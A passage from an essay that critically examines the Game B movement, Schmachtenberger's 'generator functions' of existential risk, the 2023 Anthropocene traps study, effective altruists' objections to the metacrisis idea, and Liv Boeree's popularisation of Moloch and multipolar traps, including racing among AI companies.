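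The other part is economic. He calls a good rivalrous if one person's having it deprives another, non-rivalrous if it makes no difference to the other, and anti-rivalrous if it leaves the other better off. He thinks private property keeps goods rivalrous, and he proposes sharing them like supermarket trolleys, which nobody needs to own because there are enough for the busiest hour. He says shared vehicles could replace private cars in the same way, with about a twentieth as many vehicles. He expects that people who could travel to studios and workshops for free would make music and inventions that benefit everyone else.

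The figure for vehicles looks too low. By a common estimate, cars are parked about 95% of the time, so about 5% are in use on average. Many more are on the road at rush hour, which his system has to handle.

### Could a cooperative society survive its rivals?

Alexander rejected Warg Franklin's walled garden because harsher societies outside would overpower it. Schmachtenberger agrees that warlike cultures have slaughtered gentler ones throughout history, but he offers a thought experiment in reply. A fairly small group builds a new society in which nobody gains by lying or hoarding information. Its members therefore solve problems better than outsiders, and they export the solutions, so other countries come to depend on them. They also publish their social methods for anyone to copy. He argues that nobody can turn these methods into a weapon, because adopting them changes what people want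 to do to each other.

This last claim is doubtful. People who are honest with each other can still be ruthless towards outsiders, and trust makes an army more dangerous. Hall's own example of a group whose members don't exploit one another is a team of Navy SEALs. In the same conversation, Rutt suggests that bands able to hold 150 people together wiped out bands that could manage only 80.

Rivals could also copy the inventions without adopting the ethics. Schmachtenberger says that no single innovation gives a lasting advantage, because others copy it, so his society would have to keep out-inventing the rest of the world. Hall and Rutt have in mind communities of about 150 people, or perhaps 1,500. Even if each of 1,500 members invented ten times as much as an outsider, together they would only match 15,000 outsiders. In another of Schmachtenberger's examples, two countries start with equal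 populations and wealth, but one forbids anyone to be more than ten times as rich as anyone else. He expects the country without the limit to win a war between them, because one very rich man can coordinate his resources more easily than a million people can. His reasoning suggests that a society that shares its property could be at a similar disadvantage.

### Proto-B communities

Rutt's plan for getting from Game A to Game B starts with experimental settlements called Proto-Bs. Each would try different rules, for example on how equal incomes should be. They would trade, perhaps in their own currency, and people could move easily between them and bring what they had learned. A settlement might run its own basic health care and buy the rest from outside until several settlements together could afford to provide more. Successful arrangements would spread, and settlements that failed would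 close. The plan is modest by Game B's standards and much easier to test than the theory behind it, but in the interview Rutt describes the settlements as something members want to start and reports no results.

Both founders want communities of about 150 people because the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed that a person can keep track of about that many relationships. Hall argues that everyone in a group this small is playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with people who will remember how they behaved. The threshold is much less certain than he makes it sound. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues reran the calculation from primate brains in 2021, one version gave a plausible range of 4 to 520.

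Older communities give a better idea of what to expect. Hutterite colonies own nearly everything in common, usually divide at around 150 members, and belong to a tradition almost five centuries old. They share a strict religion and have often had to flee persecution. Israel's kibbutzim survived in a market economy and through several wars, but after a debt crisis in the 1980s most gave up equal pay, partly because skilled members could earn more elsewhere. So cooperative communities can last among competitors, but they still face outside pressure on the features that make them different, and none of these has shown signs of replacing the society around it.

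### Are the common causes testable?

Schmachtenberger calls the underlying causes of many risks "generator functions". He thinks anyone who deals with one risk at a time will soon face another. NonZeroSumJames, in *WHAT IS THE META-CRISIS?*, cites his example of elephant poachers, who may move on to a more endangered species if they are stopped in one region.

*Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* attributes all human-made catastrophic risks to two generator functions. The first is win-lose games with powerful technology. The second is that people keep replacing things that repair themselves with things that don't. A forest grows back after a fire, but a house made from its timber doesn't, and the more the world depends on such fragile structures, the more easily it breaks. In the interview with Rutt, he speaks of three functions, adding that it is easier to destroy than to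 build and that solutions to narrow problems tend to cause bigger ones. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors* gives a longer, open-ended list that includes short-term incentives, and says only that "[almost] all" the risks share the same causes.

He told Rutt that he could prove the three functions cover every such risk, but that it would take longer than they had. Without the proof, it is hard to say what would count against the claim. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted rivers to grow cotton and destroyed most of the Aral Sea, with no competing firms involved. A defender could blame the Soviet Union's rivalry with the West, or move the case to the second function, but the functions explain very little if any disaster can be made to fit one of them.

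A narrower version would be testable. If win-lose competition drives a risk, the risk should fall when competition eases, and solving one problem should make related ones worse more often than by chance. Poaching might fit the second prediction, but the ozone treaty is a counterexample, because it also slowed global warming by cutting CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases.

### Anthropocene traps

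In 2023, Peter Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues at the Stockholm Resilience Centre and elsewhere published a more systematic treatment of related ideas. They took from biology the idea of an evolutionary trap, in which behaviour that once helped an animal harms it after its surroundings change. Seabirds, for example, eat plastic that resembles their food. They applied the idea to the Anthropocene, the period in which people shape the whole planet. They used participatory mapping, in which a group of specialists proposes traps, sorts them and judges how they affect one another.

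They found 14 traps. As Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps* explains, five come from the growing scale of societies, five from technology, and four from decisions whose effects fall far away or far in the future. Each trap develops in four phases. Antibiotics, for instance, began by curing deadly infections. Hospitals and farms came to depend on them, resistance spread faster than anyone monitored it, and medicine now has no easy way to do without them. Any of five mechanisms can make a trap hard to leave:

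| Mechanism | Example | Does it require rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Supply chains have no spare capacity to absorb a shock | No |
| Conflict | States can't agree to stop together | Yes |
| Tipping points | An ice sheet keeps melting after warming slows | No |
| Permanence | Nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons | No |
| Scale mismatch | One city composts its waste while world demand keeps rising | No |

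Only conflict is necessarily a multipolar trap. Competition may have helped cause the other problems, but ending it wouldn't refreeze the ice or remove long-lived chemicals from the soil. This is a good reason to doubt that one kind of remedy could deal with the whole metacrisis.

The researchers judged that 12 of the 14 traps could be at an advanced stage. Globaia says that 93% of the interactions between traps make matters worse, but this figure excludes pairs of traps with no effect on each other. In the paper's count of all pairs, 45% were reinforcing, 3% were dampening, and about half were neither. These are expert judgements, and three of the traps, including short-termism, lack reliable worldwide data. Still, a reader can dispute a particular trap or link, which is much harder to do with a generator function.

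### The argument with effective altruists

Effective altruists usually divide the world's problems into separate causes and ask where extra effort would do the most good. On their forum, a supporter of the metacrisis idea argued against this approach in an invented dialogue between two AI safety researchers. The supporter's argument is that even if ten companies adopt a safety method, an eleventh can still cause a disaster, and that after AI there will be engineered pandemics and other new dangers. The character who represents the supporter's view scores the metacrisis 10 out of 10 for scale and 9 for neglect, but only 2 for how easy it is to make progress on.

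Several readers were unpersuaded. One thought the claim that society isn't mature enough for its technology needed far more support, and pointed to the treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and CFCs. Another noted that a single solution to five problems is less likely to exist than five specialised ones. A third had once liked the concept but now thought that it wrongly suggests all the threats are about equal, and that AI was moving too fast for cultural change to help.

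That last objection matters a great deal. Suppose we face five independent risks of catastrophe over a decade, one of them from AI. One project could remove the AI risk, and another could halve all five risks by weakening a common cause.

| Risks per decade | Total risk now | AI risk removed | All five halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% each | 9.6% | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| AI 8%, the others 0.5% each | 9.8% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

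If the risks are equal, working on the common cause is worthwhile even if it is only about two-fifths as likely to succeed as the specialised project. If AI is most of the danger, the specialised project is better even when both are equally likely to succeed. Schmachtenberger might reply that AI makes the other risks worse, which he and Hagens discuss in organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), but that also strengthens the case for dealing with AI first.

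The supporter ended with a smaller claim, that effective altruists should treat the metacrisis as one way of looking at problems rather than as a cause to fund. That seems right, because the concept can prompt someone to ask whether a solution will merely move the harm elsewhere, even if they don't believe that every risk has the same root.

### Liv Boeree's Moloch

Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, introduced Moloch to people who were unlikely to read Alexander's essay. She prefers everyday examples, such as Instagram's beauty filters, which Moontower Meta singles out. Someone who edits her face looks better than her friends until they edit theirs too. Then nobody stands out, and everyone has a less realistic idea of what faces look like. On the podcast Clearer Thinking in November 2023, she used the arms race as her example.

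The first episode of the podcast *Win-Win with Liv Boeree* (2023) was a long conversation with Schmachtenberger about Moloch, the metacrisis and AI. It has more than 265,000 views on YouTube, and its notes link to Alexander's essay. Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition* lists the essay beside Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons*, which offers evidence that people escape multipolar traps.

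Boeree treats "Moloch" and "multipolar trap" as two names for the same thing. This leaves out Alexander's larger forecast that competition will strip away every human value, which makes her version easier to defend. She is also less hostile to competition than Schmachtenberger, and on her podcast she looks for healthier ways to use it.

Her TED talk applied the idea to AI companies. When she posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *ted talk on moloch and ai*, a researcher who works on cooperation between AI systems praised nearly all of it but doubted her advice to company leaders. The researcher thought that a chief executive who refused to race might lose the job, and that reducing the penalty for refusing would help more.
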